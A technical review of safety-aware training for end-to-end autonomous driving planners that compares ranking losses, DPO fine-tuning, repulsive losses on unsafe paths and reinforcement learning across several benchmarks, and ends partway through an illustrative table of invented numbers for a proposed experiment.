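A penalty on the predicted path gives the network no information about the paths it did not predict. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to compare many paths. The network takes in images from six cameras, the car's own motion and a command to turn or go straight. A simple model of vehicle motion generates 512 paths that the car could physically drive in the next three seconds, and the network scores each from 0 to 100, with lower scores for better paths.

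Other road users may behave in several ways, so the network predicts six possible futures and a cost for each. For the first second of a path, the planner uses the highest of the six costs. After that, it uses their average, weighted by the probability of each future. It then blends low-cost versions of each manoeuvre and selects the blend with the lowest cost.

Training compares the cost *C*\* of the human path with the cost *C*<sub>i</sub> of each sampled path:

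$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} \max\big(0,\; C^* - C_i + m_i\big)$$

The set 𝒦 contains the 32 paths in the scene that violate the ranking most. The required difference *m*<sub>i</sub> grows with distance from the human path and jumps if the sampled path causes a collision or leaves the road. Suppose the human path has a cost of 10 and a path 30 cm away has a cost of 15. If the nearby path is clear, the required difference might be 3, so the loss is zero. If it clips a parked car, the required difference might be 40, so the loss is 35. An imitation loss would be close to zero for this path because it is only 30 cm from the human path.

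The comparison resembles inferring a constraint from actions that a driver declined, except that a collision check, rather than the driver's choice, determines which alternatives were dangerous. The table shows how the source of the required difference affects the plans. Abouelazm and colleagues tested each version on nuScenes and, without further training, on recordings from a research car in Germany.

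| Source of the required difference | Average distance from human path, nuScenes | Collision rate, nuScenes | Collision rate, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | 0.72 m | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.88 m | 0.11% | 1.48% |
| All three | 0.71 m | 0.07% | 0.68% |

Ranking plans only by their distance from the human path adds little to imitation. Adding the safety checks cut the collision rate on nuScenes by about two thirds, and the plans stayed as close to the human path as before. This is good evidence that the demonstrations lacked useful information about danger. The safety checks alone did worse than the combination, so the human path also contributed something that the checks did not.

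Further comparisons show a trade-off between accuracy and safety. When the collision check used only the most likely future, the plans came within 0.64 m of the human path and collided in 0.12% of cases. When it also used less likely futures, the distance rose to 0.71 m and the collision rate fell to 0.07%. A developer who chose between these versions by imitation error would therefore pick the one that collides more often. However, both versions had few collisions. At three seconds, the rates were 0.26% and 0.18%, or roughly 16 and 11 of about 6,000 test frames.

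More pessimism did not always help. Counting the worst future for all three seconds, instead of only the first, raised the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.19%. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that a long worst-case period favours conservative responses to unlikely futures.

In the German recordings, the 0.68% collision rate compares with 2.73% for SparseDrive-S, a planner with the same perception design that predicts paths directly. But the learned costs separated safe from unsafe paths much less well there than on nuScenes. In a random pair of one safe and one unsafe candidate from the same scene, the unsafe one had the higher cost 86% of the time on nuScenes and 63% in Germany. Guessing would give 50%. Both tests were open-loop.

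The safety checks concern collisions, so a path that misses a cyclist by 5 cm does not necessarily receive a higher cost than one that leaves a metre. Because the cost is explicit, an engineer could easily add a penalty for small clearances later. Abouelazm and colleagues made a similar change without retraining the network when they raised the cost of paths through a junction after a radio signal indicated a red light.

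### DriveDPO and ranked pairs

A planner can also learn the ranking as a set of probabilities. DriveDPO, which Shang and colleagues published in 2025, receives camera images, lidar and the car's motion, and chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 paths. It gives each path a probability and follows the most probable one. Training fits these probabilities to a target that combines closeness to the human path with safety:

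$$p_i \;\propto\; e^{-0.1\,d_i}\, S_i$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is the Euclidean distance between path *i* and the human path, summed over all waypoints, and *S*<sub>i</sub> is the path's PDM Score in NAVSIM's simulator. A path that leads to an at-fault collision can have a score of zero, which makes its target zero however closely it resembles the human path. A path at distance 5 with a score of 0.9 gets a larger target than one at distance 1 with a score of 0.5, since 0.61 × 0.9 = 0.55 and 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45.

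Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language-model training that works with pairs of outputs. For each scene, the policy samples 1,024 paths. The preferred path *a*<sub>w</sub> has the highest combined target. The rejected path *a*<sub>l</sub> is the one closest to the human path among those with a PDM Score below 0.3. With π<sub>ref</sub> as a fixed reference policy, the loss is

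$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. If the policy and the reference agree, the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one, it falls to 0.63. The rejected path is deliberately hard to recognise as dangerous. A path straight into a wall would be a poor training example, because the policy would hardly consider it.

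The table shows the effect of each part on NAVSIM. Higher scores are better.

| Training | PDM Score | Collision | Time to collision | Staying on the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 77.5 |
| PDM Score only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 97.3 | 85.9 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 93.6 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| Both, then DPO with the lowest-ranked path rejected | 89.3 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 83.5 |
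| Both, then DPO with a close unsafe path rejected | 90.0 | 98.5 | 94.8 | 98.1 | 84.3 |

Training on the PDM Score alone raised the overall result by 4.7 points over imitation. The policy drove farther and stayed on the road more often, but its collision and time-to-collision scores got worse. Shang and colleagues explain that a policy trained without human paths tends to drive aggressively. So the policy learned something about safety margins from the demonstrations that it did not learn from the hand-written score.

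In DriveDPO, rejecting close unsafe paths instead of the lowest-ranked ones raised the overall score by 0.7 points. The collision score rose by only 0.1 and the time-to-collision score by 0.2, so most of the gain came from progress and staying on the road. In the same comparison, DRAMA, a planner that learned only from human paths, had an overall score of 85.5 and the same time-to-collision score as DriveDPO, 94.8.

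### Unsafe paths close to the demonstrated one

Many recent planners generate a path from noise instead of choosing one from a fixed list, so training cannot adjust the probabilities of listed paths. *Beyond Imitation* introduced BeyondDrive, which adds a loss that pushes the generated path away from an unsafe one. BeyondDrive looks for unsafe paths close to the human path, since an imitation loss can barely distinguish them from it. *ReWorld* (2026) uses the same kind of loss. For each scene, it scores a set of candidate paths in NAVSIM's simulator and selects the low-scoring one nearest to the human path.

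A push away from something needs a limit. If the loss falls steadily as the distance from the unsafe path grows, training can always lower it by moving farther away. *ReWorld* acknowledges that its repulsive loss has no lower bound, and gives it only a small weight beside the imitation loss. Even then, the push can shift the result. Suppose the unsafe path is 0.8 m to the right of the human path, and *x* is how far the planned path lies to the left of the human one. With a weight of 0.2 on the push, the combined loss is

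$$x^2 - 0.2\,(0.8 + x)$$

which is lowest at *x* = 0.1. The policy would therefore learn to drive 10 cm to the left of the demonstrator. This adds to the margin on the right, but its size comes from the chosen weight and has nothing to do with how dangerous the right-hand side is. If there were an equally strong push from the left, the two would cancel out.

In parking, this kind of shift can ruin a precise manoeuvre. *DriftParking* (2026) therefore weakens the push as the predicted path approaches the human one. It also creates unsafe examples by bending each human path with its endpoints fixed, so it does not need a benchmark's score to select them.

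Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, limit the push in a different way. Their planner, NegWAM, receives one camera image and the car's recent positions, and generates both future video and a four-second path. They trained it first on human driving and then on unsafe paths from a list of 16,000. For each scene, they kept paths whose average distance from the human path was between 0.3 m and 1.0 m and whose score in the second version of NAVSIM was zero. At least one such path existed for 85.8% of the training samples, so in most samples a path can average within a metre of a good driver's path and still be unsafe.

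If *a* is the distance between the unsafe path and the human path, and *d* is the distance between the unsafe path and the planned one, the repulsive loss is

$$\max(0,\; 0.9\,a - d)$$

The median *a* was 0.80 m. At that value, the loss is positive only when *d* is less than 0.72 m. When the plan matches the human path, *d* equals *a* and the loss is zero, so the loss does not distort a perfect imitation. It also never pushes the plan to leave more room than the demonstrator left.

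NegWAM also uses the same unsafe paths in a second loss. During this stage of training, the network scores the human path and the unsafe paths against the camera image, and the loss rewards it for scoring the human path highest. The developers hope that this comparison improves the features the network uses to plan. They remove the scoring component before the car drives.

Zhang and colleagues tested each part on navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes. The original planner scored 37.7, and further imitation training for the same number of steps raised this to 38.2. The planner scored 39.1 with the repulsive loss alone, 38.8 with the comparison alone and 40.4 with both. The extra imitation training is a useful control because it separates the effect of the unsafe paths from that of longer training.

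The size of the gain is less certain. The benchmark has no separate validation set, so the researchers compared settings on the test scenes. The reported score of 40.4 was the best, and other learning rates and loss weights gave scores from 39.0 to 39.8.

The individual scores show where the improvement came from. The table compares NegWAM with DriveWAM, the kind of planner it builds on, and with a version of BeyondDrive that Zhang and colleagues adapted to the same network. The follow-up scenes make up the second stage of NAVSIM's newer test.

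| Score | DriveWAM | BeyondDrive | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 37.7 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Staying on the road, first scenes | 88.7 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Collision, first scenes | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Time to collision, first scenes | 95.6 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Staying on the road, follow-up scenes | 75.8 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| Collision, follow-up scenes | 79.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 |
| Time to collision, follow-up scenes | 75.7 | 77.7 | 75.3 |

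NegWAM became better at staying on the road but not at avoiding collisions, probably because unsafe paths within a metre of the human path cross the edge of the road more often than they hit another road user. BeyondDrive had better collision and time-to-collision scores than NegWAM in the follow-up scenes, despite its lower overall score.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

All of these methods judge paths in scenes that a human driver reached, whereas reinforcement learning scores the policy's own driving in a simulator. A common way to combine it with imitation is to maximise

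$$J(\theta) = E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\, E_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward when the policy drives, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The second term increases with the probability the policy gives to the recorded actions in the dataset *D*. The reward supplies information about danger, while the demonstrations discourage odd behaviour that the reward does not penalise.

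Waymo's 2022 study *Imitation Is Not Enough* combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using simple rewards and more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data. It grouped test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, which were common in the 
recordings. In the hardest scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

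Waymo also compared the combined method, BC-SAC, with MGAIL, a form of imitation in which the policy practises in simulation without a safety reward. Every method failed more often in harder scenarios, but BC-SAC always failed least, and its performance deteriorated least. Since MGAIL also practises in simulation, BC-SAC's lead suggests that the reward helped in addition to the practice. The reward helped most in scenarios where ordinary recordings contain little useful experience, which fits the earlier argument about rare hazards.

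A collision penalty gives a policy no incentive to leave more room than the simulated traffic makes necessary, so fewer failures do not necessarily mean larger margins. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car never brakes harder than 3 m/s² in the simulator, a gap of less than a metre is enough to avoid a collision. If it sometimes brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car needs about 18 m. A policy trained only on the gentler traffic could receive a perfect safety reward and still follow far too closely on the road.

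A penalty may also lead to late, hard braking, as it did for the policies that Grislain and colleagues trained with a restricted view. To make the policy slow down earlier, the designer also has to penalise closeness or a short time to collision.

Later work has tried to keep the benefits of both imitation and reinforcement learning. Nuro, a self-driving company, presented a combination of the two in 2024. It argued that reinforcement learning can adapt to unfamiliar situations but needs a reward for human-like driving, which is hard to define. Other developers reduce the computation needed for simulation by first training the policy on simple geometric scenes and then transferring it to camera images.

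*SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian et al., 2026) combines reinforcement learning with corrected demonstrations. Its model takes camera images and text as input and generates text reasoning before it plans a path. If the time to collision in a recording falls below a threshold, the method treats the driver's path as a negative example. A program then generates alternative paths that follow the lane at different speeds, and the model is trained to imitate the one with the highest PDM Score.

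This addresses unsafe habits in the demonstrations, which most of the other methods leave in place. But the threshold misses a driver who follows too closely at the same speed as the car ahead. The corrected path also differs only in speed along the lane, so it cannot teach the policy to leave a cyclist more room.

The final stage of SafeAlign-VLA's training uses reinforcement learning. The model samples several paths for a scene, and training favours those with a higher reward than the rest of the group. The safe and unsafe examples serve as reference points in each group. The model reached a PDM Score of 89.1 on NAVSIM, 1.3% higher than the same model without negative examples.

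### Training and testing on the same score

Several of these planners are trained with much the same score that is later used to evaluate them. DriveDPO uses the PDM Score to build its targets and choose its pairs, and the same score is its main reported result. NegWAM uses the NAVSIM v2 score to find unsafe paths and to test the finished planner. SafeAlign-VLA selects its corrected paths by the PDM Score. The scoring network in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, 2026) similarly learns to reproduce an oracle's separate scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency.

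The test scenes differ from the training scenes, so a better result shows that the planner learned to score well on new recordings. Only a different kind of test could show whether the score rewards a suitable safety margin.

The formulas give some reason for concern. Suppose two paths avoid collisions, are fully comfortable and stay above the time-to-collision threshold. If one achieves 80% of the possible progress and the other 90%, then with the weights given earlier their PDM Scores are

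$$\frac{5(0.8)+5+2}{12} = 0.92 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5(0.9)+5+2}{12} = 0.96$$

The faster path scores higher even if it leaves half as much room. Training on this score can therefore reduce a margin that imitation would have preserved, until the time to collision approaches the threshold.

A path that fails the time-to-collision test but is otherwise perfect still scores 7/12, or 0.58. DriveDPO rejects only paths that score below 0.3, so it would never use this path as an unsafe example in fine-tuning. NegWAM would not use it either, because its unsafe examples must score zero. According to Kirby, time to collision accounts for 5 of the 16 points in the weighted part of NAVSIM's newer score, so failing that test alone cannot reduce the total to zero. The unsafe examples therefore exclude paths that merely pass too close, and mostly show crashes, departures from the road and breaches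 of traffic rules.

Shang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the PDM Score cannot capture every risk in complex traffic, and that the design of its rules and the precision of the simulator limit their preferences. They suggest that future methods look for preferences in recorded driving instead. That would avoid the benchmark's rules, but researchers would again have to decide which recorded habits are safe.

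Zhang and colleagues argue that unsafe behaviour is often easier to describe than the full range of good driving. This is reasonable for crashes, since people disagree less about what counts as a collision than about the best following distance. The researchers use the score only to select negative examples before training, not while the car drives, but its omissions can still shape the policy.

Both papers also show scenes in which their planner behaves more cautiously. For instance, DriveDPO slows earlier after fine-tuning, and NegWAM moves away from a parked car whose door is opening. These are the right behaviours to look for, but a few selected scenes cannot show how often the planners behave this way.

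Tests with other measures provide a better check. On Bench2Drive, DriveDPO had a driving score of 62.02 and completed 30.62% of routes without an infraction. TCP, the best of the older planners in the comparison, had 59.90 and 30.00%. The difference in completed routes is about one route out of 220. Shang and colleagues did not include a version without the safety training, so this test does not isolate its effect. SafeAlign-VLA had a collision rate of 3.36% on DeepAccident, a second dataset that focuses on dangerous situations.

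In the most informative of these checks, Zhang and colleagues tested NegWAM in HUGSIM without training it there. HUGSIM's score also combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, but in closed loop.

| Difficulty in HUGSIM | DriveWAM | NegWAM | UniAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 | 48.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 | 29.5 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
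| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 | 28.9 |

The overall score rose by 3.4 points, but Zhang and colleagues note that the benefit varied with difficulty. The entire gain came from easy scenarios. In the three harder groups, NegWAM did slightly worse than the planner without the unsafe examples and clearly worse than the older UniAD. In Waymo's study, by contrast, the benefit was largest in the hardest scenarios, after the policy had practised driving and learned from the results.

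## Whether risk targets make policies more cautious in unseen scenarios

To show that risk targets make a policy more cautious in unseen scenarios, a study has to measure the policy's safety margins, because a policy may crash less often without being more cautious. The study also has to test the policy on at least one type of hazard that was kept out of training, because a new test may otherwise contain only familiar kinds of hazard.

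### Caution and fewer collisions

Suppose a policy passes parked cars at 10 m/s. It aims to leave a gap of 0.4 m, but its steering can be off by 0.5 m, so it sometimes scrapes one. Further training makes the steering accurate to 5 cm. The scrapes stop, but the policy still drives at 10 m/s and aims to leave 0.4 m. If somebody opens a door 0.9 m into the road, the car hits it. A cautious policy would have left 1.2 m, or slowed down where the road was too narrow for that.

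Collisions would fall sharply in this case, even though the intended margin never changed. DRiF's results on Bench2Drive also don't establish whether the intended margin changed. Its collisions fell while its speed relative to other traffic rose slightly, which could be due to better steering, quicker reactions or more room beside hazards.

Three measurements would help to tell these apart: the clearance to the nearest road user, the time headway, and the approach speed (the speed at a fixed distance before a hazard). The timing matters because, if a pedestrian steps out and the car brakes at 8 m/s², the braking shows that the policy reacted, while the speed before the pedestrian moved shows whether it had allowed for that possibility.

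A low approach speed alone does not show that a policy is responding to a hazard, since a policy such as DiffusionDrive may plan short distances whether or not a pedestrian is there. Measuring caution therefore requires a comparison scene without the hazard.

### What counts as an unseen scenario

Most benchmarks test a policy on new routes but familiar events. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that Bench2Drive's training data spans 44 scenario types. The test routes use the same types, so a policy that avoids hitting a merging car has usually trained on other merging cars.

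New streets, weather and cities can test whether a policy recognises a known hazard in different surroundings. To test an unseen scenario, researchers have to remove a whole type of event, such as every cyclist swerving around a parked car, from the demonstrations, the risk labels and any simulator used for training. Otherwise a risk head might have learned about swerving cyclists directly, and the test would only show that the extra labels included them.

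A result on a held-out hazard is hard to interpret without a description of the most similar scenarios left in the training data. A policy trained on motorcyclists swinging out has to generalize less than one that has only seen two-wheelers riding straight.

### RaWMPC in the rain

Sun and colleagues claim that their system, RaWMPC, drives better than imitation policies in unseen scenarios because it has learned about risk. It contains a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop after a given series of actions. While the car drives, another network proposes ten action sequences, and the world model predicts the consequences of each over the next ten steps. The car follows the sequence with the lowest cost:

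$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \eta_k\Big(-D_k + \sum_j \lambda_j E_{k,j}\Big)$$

Here *D*<sub>k</sub> is the progress towards the destination in step *k*, and *E*<sub>k,j</sub> is the predicted probability of event *j*. The weight λ is 30 for a collision, 15 for ignoring a traffic sign and 10 for leaving the lane. The factor η falls from 1 to 1/8, so distant predictions count less.

In a single step with η = 1 and progress measured in metres, an action that gains 1 m with a 4% chance of collision has a cost of −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. An action that gains 0.5 m with a 1% chance has a cost of −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the policy chooses the slower action. But if the world model predicts no chance of collision whether the car passes a cyclist at 10 cm or at 1 m, both passes have the same cost for the same progress. The policy leaves extra room only if the model's predictions are uncertain enough to give the close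 pass some risk.

The world model cannot learn about crashes from safe driving alone, so during training the car sometimes takes actions that the model predicts will have bad outcomes. By the end of training, it does so in about 30% of segments. No stage requires an expert's actions as labels.

To see how policies handle unfamiliar conditions, Sun and colleagues trained one version of each policy in sunny and rainy weather and another in sunny weather only, then tested both in rain. The policies included LAW, WoTE and SimLingo, which learn by imitation.

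| Policy | Driving score, trained on sun and rain | Driving score, trained on sun only | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAW | 34.54 | 23.58 | 32% |
| WoTE | 36.54 | 28.65 | 22% |
| SimLingo | 51.69 | 33.49 | 35% |
| RaWMPC | 53.67 | 41.36 | 23% |

RaWMPC has the highest score in both columns, but the evidence that it is less affected by removing rain from training is mixed. Its score fell by about the same proportion as WoTE's, but its success rate fell by 28%, from 14.96% to 10.83% of routes, while the others' fell by between 34% and 50%.

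Testing in rain changed how hazards looked, but the types of hazard stayed the same. Sun and colleagues write that RaWMPC maintains safe clearance under uncertainty, and they illustrate this with one left turn. The comparison reports only driving scores and success rates. Cars need longer gaps on wet roads, so measuring each policy's headway in sunny and rainy weather would have tested caution directly.

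RaWMPC also differs from the imitation policies in its network, its training data and how it chooses actions, so the weather test does not isolate the effect of learning about risk. Another experiment comes closer by removing the risky actions that the car tried on purpose during training. Without them, the driving score on ordinary Bench2Drive fell from 88.31 to 83.86, so practice with danger seems to help, at least on familiar event types. The score fell further, to 61.35, when the car carried out the proposed actions without comparing their estimated risks. RaWMPC's risk estimates matter because they determine what the car does, unlike those of a risk head that shares only features with the planner.

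### DriveZero in an unfamiliar simulator

DriveZero, which a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV presented in September 2026, learns about danger through a reward. A teacher policy receives the exact positions of other road users and trains in simulated traffic. Serious safety failures bring a penalty and end the drive. The rest of the reward is mainly the product of six scores for safety, rule compliance and comfort, so a comfortable ride cannot make up for a dangerous one. A camera-only policy then copies the teacher's paths instead of human ones. It also learns to predict the parts of the PDM Score and uses these predictions to choose among its candidate paths.

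Because DriveZero trains on that score, HUGSIM is a more independent test than NAVSIM. Without any training in HUGSIM, DriveZero scored 39.4, compared with 38.5 for GigaPixel, the best earlier policy in the comparison. HUGSIM reconstructs its streets from four datasets, including Waymo's. DriveZero learned to plan from a different dataset, nuPlan, but its image network had also trained on Waymo images, so not all the places and cameras were new to it.

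The hazards may not have been new either. In one of the published HUGSIM drives, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and a version of DriveZero trained on more data slows in time and keeps a safe gap, as a policy with a safety margin should. But the teacher's simulator can include cars that brake in front of the teacher, so DriveZero may have learned from similar events even if the street was new to it.

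A comparison on NAVSIM shows what the teacher contributed. The three versions differed only in the paths they copied.

| Paths in training | PDM Score | Collision | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.92 | 98.76 | 95.30 | 91.99 |
| Teacher | 93.61 | 98.60 | 95.27 | 91.64 |
| Teacher, with additional destinations | 94.41 | 99.17 | 96.29 | 91.79 |

Training the policy on paths from a teacher that had learned to avoid collisions worked no better than training it on human paths. The policy did better only when the teacher also drove each scene towards other destinations, which gave the policy several examples per recording. The differences are small, but they suggest that the variety of examples helped more than the teacher's ability to avoid collisions.

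Adding 237,000 simulated scenes raised the HUGSIM score to 46.6, while the share of each route completed hardly changed (53.9% to 54.5%). On the follow-up scenes of navhard, the larger dataset reduced the progress score from 81.2 to 76.2 and raised the time-to-collision score from 88.3 to 92.7. A more cautious policy would produce this pattern, since it would give up some progress for more time to collision. But on the first set of navhard scenes, progress fell by 3 points and the time-to-collision score did not improve. The time-to-collision score is also pass-or-fail, so it does not show how much room the policy left. Both versions used the same kinds of training target, so the change came from the broader data.

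### From Boston to Singapore

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human drivers from 3,200 recorded scenarios in Boston, then tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. The policy receives the map and the positions of nearby vehicles, so it does not have to interpret images. It reached its goal in only 42% of the Singapore scenarios.

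NOMAD then trains the policy on Singapore's map in generated traffic, where the same policy controls every moving car. The policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Another term keeps the policy close to its Boston version, which preserves some of its human driving style. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on how the researchers balanced success against human-like driving. They used no recorded driving from Singapore as training examples.

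The table shows the causes of failure in Singapore. Some drives both left the road and collided, so they count in two rows.

| Failure | Boston policy | After practice on Singapore's map |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Collided | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Ran out of time only | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| Any failure | 57.7% | 7.7% |

Most of the gain came from staying on the road and arriving in time. Collisions also fell substantially, but a car that stays on the correct side of the road avoids some collisions however closely it follows other cars. In a Boston test of a policy from Singapore, for example, one car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on.

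Wang and colleagues also trained the policy with the same practice and penalties, but only on Boston's roads. It then did better in Singapore than the cloned policy, but much worse than NOMAD. So a penalty for crashing did not by itself prepare the policy for a new city. However, most of the original failures involved the shape of the road, so this result provides little evidence about whether caution around other vehicles would transfer.

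Singapore was also only partly unseen, because the training and test maps came from the same district and only the recorded traffic was new. The test scenes had about as many vehicles per kilometre of lane as the generated ones, but the vehicles were much closer together, with a median distance to the nearest vehicle of 27 m, compared with 124 m. This would have been a good opportunity to check whether the policy kept suitable gaps in closer traffic than it had trained in.

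The study's measure of realism includes distances and times to collision, but it scores a policy on how closely it matches Singapore's drivers, so a policy that kept twice their headway would score lower. The results therefore show that a policy can adapt to a city without demonstrations from that city, but not that it became more cautious.

### Rare hazards in NeuroNCAP

NeuroNCAP comes closer to testing rare hazards, because it places another vehicle on a collision course with the car in a reconstructed street. The other vehicle is stopped in the car's lane, driving towards the car or approaching from the side. According to *PrismAD* (2026), a policy receives full marks for avoiding the collision and partial marks for reducing the speed of impact. A policy that misses the other vehicle by 10 cm therefore scores the same as one that misses it by 2 m.

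In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (October 2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues examined why the planner DiffusionDrive crashes in this test. They counted the other vehicle as detected if the network found it in at least half of the observations made when it was 5 to 35 m away.

| Position of the other vehicle | Detected, no crash | Detected, crash | Missed, no crash | Missed, crash |
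|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary ahead | 82.9% | 6.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Oncoming | 41.7% | 52.5% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| From the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The network had detected the vehicle it hit in 95.9% of its collisions. Detecting a vehicle is easier than predicting that it will collide with the car, so a risk target might still help, though Seyam and colleagues improved the planner without one.

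A search program generates 50 dangerous scenes for each planner by steering another vehicle to threaten the path that planner would choose. A second program calculates the escape path with the most clearance, and rejects the scene if no path can stay 4 m away after a one-second delay. The planner then trains on the escape paths as ordinary command labels, mixed with normal driving, while its perception stays fixed.

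Collision rates in NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for another planner, SparseDrive. This is strong evidence that imitation can teach avoidance if the demonstrations contain it. But when DiffusionDrive trained on the scenes designed for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 points instead of 18.3. If the escape paths had taught a general habit of keeping clear, the choice of scenes should have mattered less.

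Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) published a similar experiment, *CriticalScenes*, in November. They inserted threatening vehicles into recorded street scenes, calculated paths that avoided them, and trained driving models on 100 of the resulting scenes. SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved only modestly there, although its predictions on recorded scenes became much better.

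Part of SparseDrive's gain may come from a change to the planner. SparseDrive builds its plan from a list of basic paths, and Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive ones to the original 18. A planner with no sharp swerve on its list may crash even when it has detected the danger. The team also stopped SparseDrive's training when its closed-loop performance peaked, which could somewhat inflate the final figure. SparseDrive's starting rate was nearly twice the 28.0% in the other experiment, so the test set-ups evidently differ and the final rates are not comparable.

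Neither experiment held out a type of hazard from training. The training scenes of *CriticalScenes* included crossing traffic, oncoming vehicles and obstacles that required braking, which closely match NeuroNCAP's three categories. Seyam and colleagues let their search find the types of attack, which could include head-on approaches. Both experiments tested the planners in new scenes on new streets.

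In NeuroNCAP, the separate monitor described earlier also used an explicit risk estimate, and it prevented most of UniAD's collisions by stopping the car at each alarm. It left the planner unchanged, so this result does isolate the effect of the risk estimate. However, the monitor acted as an emergency brake and did not make the driving policy itself more careful.

### When the risk estimate is wrong

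A risk head is learned, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs just as the planner can. For example, the path costs learned by Abouelazm and colleagues' planner were much less reliable on German roads than on nuScenes. If the risk head assigns a low risk to an unusual vehicle, a policy that relies on that estimate may be less careful around the vehicle than one that slows for anything unfamiliar.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. RaWMPC's world model predicted 99% of the collisions with pedestrians in its test data, but only 52% of its warnings were correct. Its overall accuracy was 96%. These figures imply that about 4% of the test cases led to a collision and that the model raised false alarms in about 4% of the rest. If only one case in 1,000 led to a collision and the error rates stayed the same, the model would raise roughly 40 false alarms for every correct warning.

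Stopping needlessly can be dangerous, though Sun and colleagues reasonably argue that false alarms are preferable to missed collisions. RaWMPC also compares several actions, so an alarm does not always make it stop. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports on a driving policy that caused a collision in 35 of 150 simulated scenes. Developers then added an emergency brake and replayed the same scenes.

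| Outcome of those 35 scenes with the emergency brake | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Full score | 9 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 11 |
| The car still caused a collision | 9 |
| The car left the road or strayed too far from its route | 4 |
| Too little progress | 2 |

The brake prevented 26 of the 35 at-fault collisions, but in 11 cases the car was hit from behind instead, which the benchmark does not count as the car's fault. Of the 65 scenes with a full score without the brake, 56 kept it, and in three the car now caused a collision.

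A policy can also become stuck. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) describes a planner with a separate brake output. In one configuration, collisions with vehicles on Bench2Drive fell from 0.66 to 0.42 per route. But the car failed to finish 42 routes because it was blocked, and in 26 of these the brake output held it still while the planned path had it moving, mostly at 2 to 3.5 m/s. Some of the fall in collisions may be due to the time the car spent standing still.

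Better demonstrations may also reduce the need for a risk target. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* replaces part of a planner with a component that scores each possible speed by whether it would lead to a collision. On the second version of NAVSIM, where the demonstrators are human, this raised the score from 31.9 to 38.0. With the rule-based expert PDM-Lite as the demonstrator, the method performed comparably to direct imitation. According to the paper, this is because a safety signal helps most when the demonstrations are noisy.

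### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies changes only the risk target and then measures caution around a held-out type of hazard. Such an experiment would train the same network on the same demonstrations in three different ways.

1. The network learns only from the command labels.
2. It also learns to predict the time to collision with each nearby road user.
3. It also learns to predict the colour of each nearby road user.

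The colour target controls for the general benefit of a second task. To predict colours, the network has to find the same road users, but it does not have to estimate how they are moving. The risk and colour targets should supply the same number of labels, and their loss weights should make their gradients about equally large. Otherwise the risk target might do better simply because it changes the network more.

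Suppose the held-out hazard is a cyclist who will have to swing out around a parked car. The researchers remove every such event from the training data but keep cyclists who ride straight and cars that merge. They then test each version of the policy in closed loop on three kinds of scene: familiar merging cars, the cyclist behind the parked car, and a harmless lookalike in which a barrier separates the same cyclist and parked car from the road.

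The numbers below are invented. They show four results that the risk target could produce on a road where the policy normally drives at 10 m/s. Speeds are in m/s, measured 20 m before the car reaches the other road user and before that road user changes course.

| Training and possible result | Speed, familiar hazard | Speed, held-out hazard | Speed, lookalike | Clearance, held-out hazard | Collisions per 100 held-out scenes |
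|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command labels only | 8.5 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.8 m | 20 |
| Colour target | 8.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.8 m | 18 |
| Risk target: caution | 7.2 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 1.4 m | 8 |
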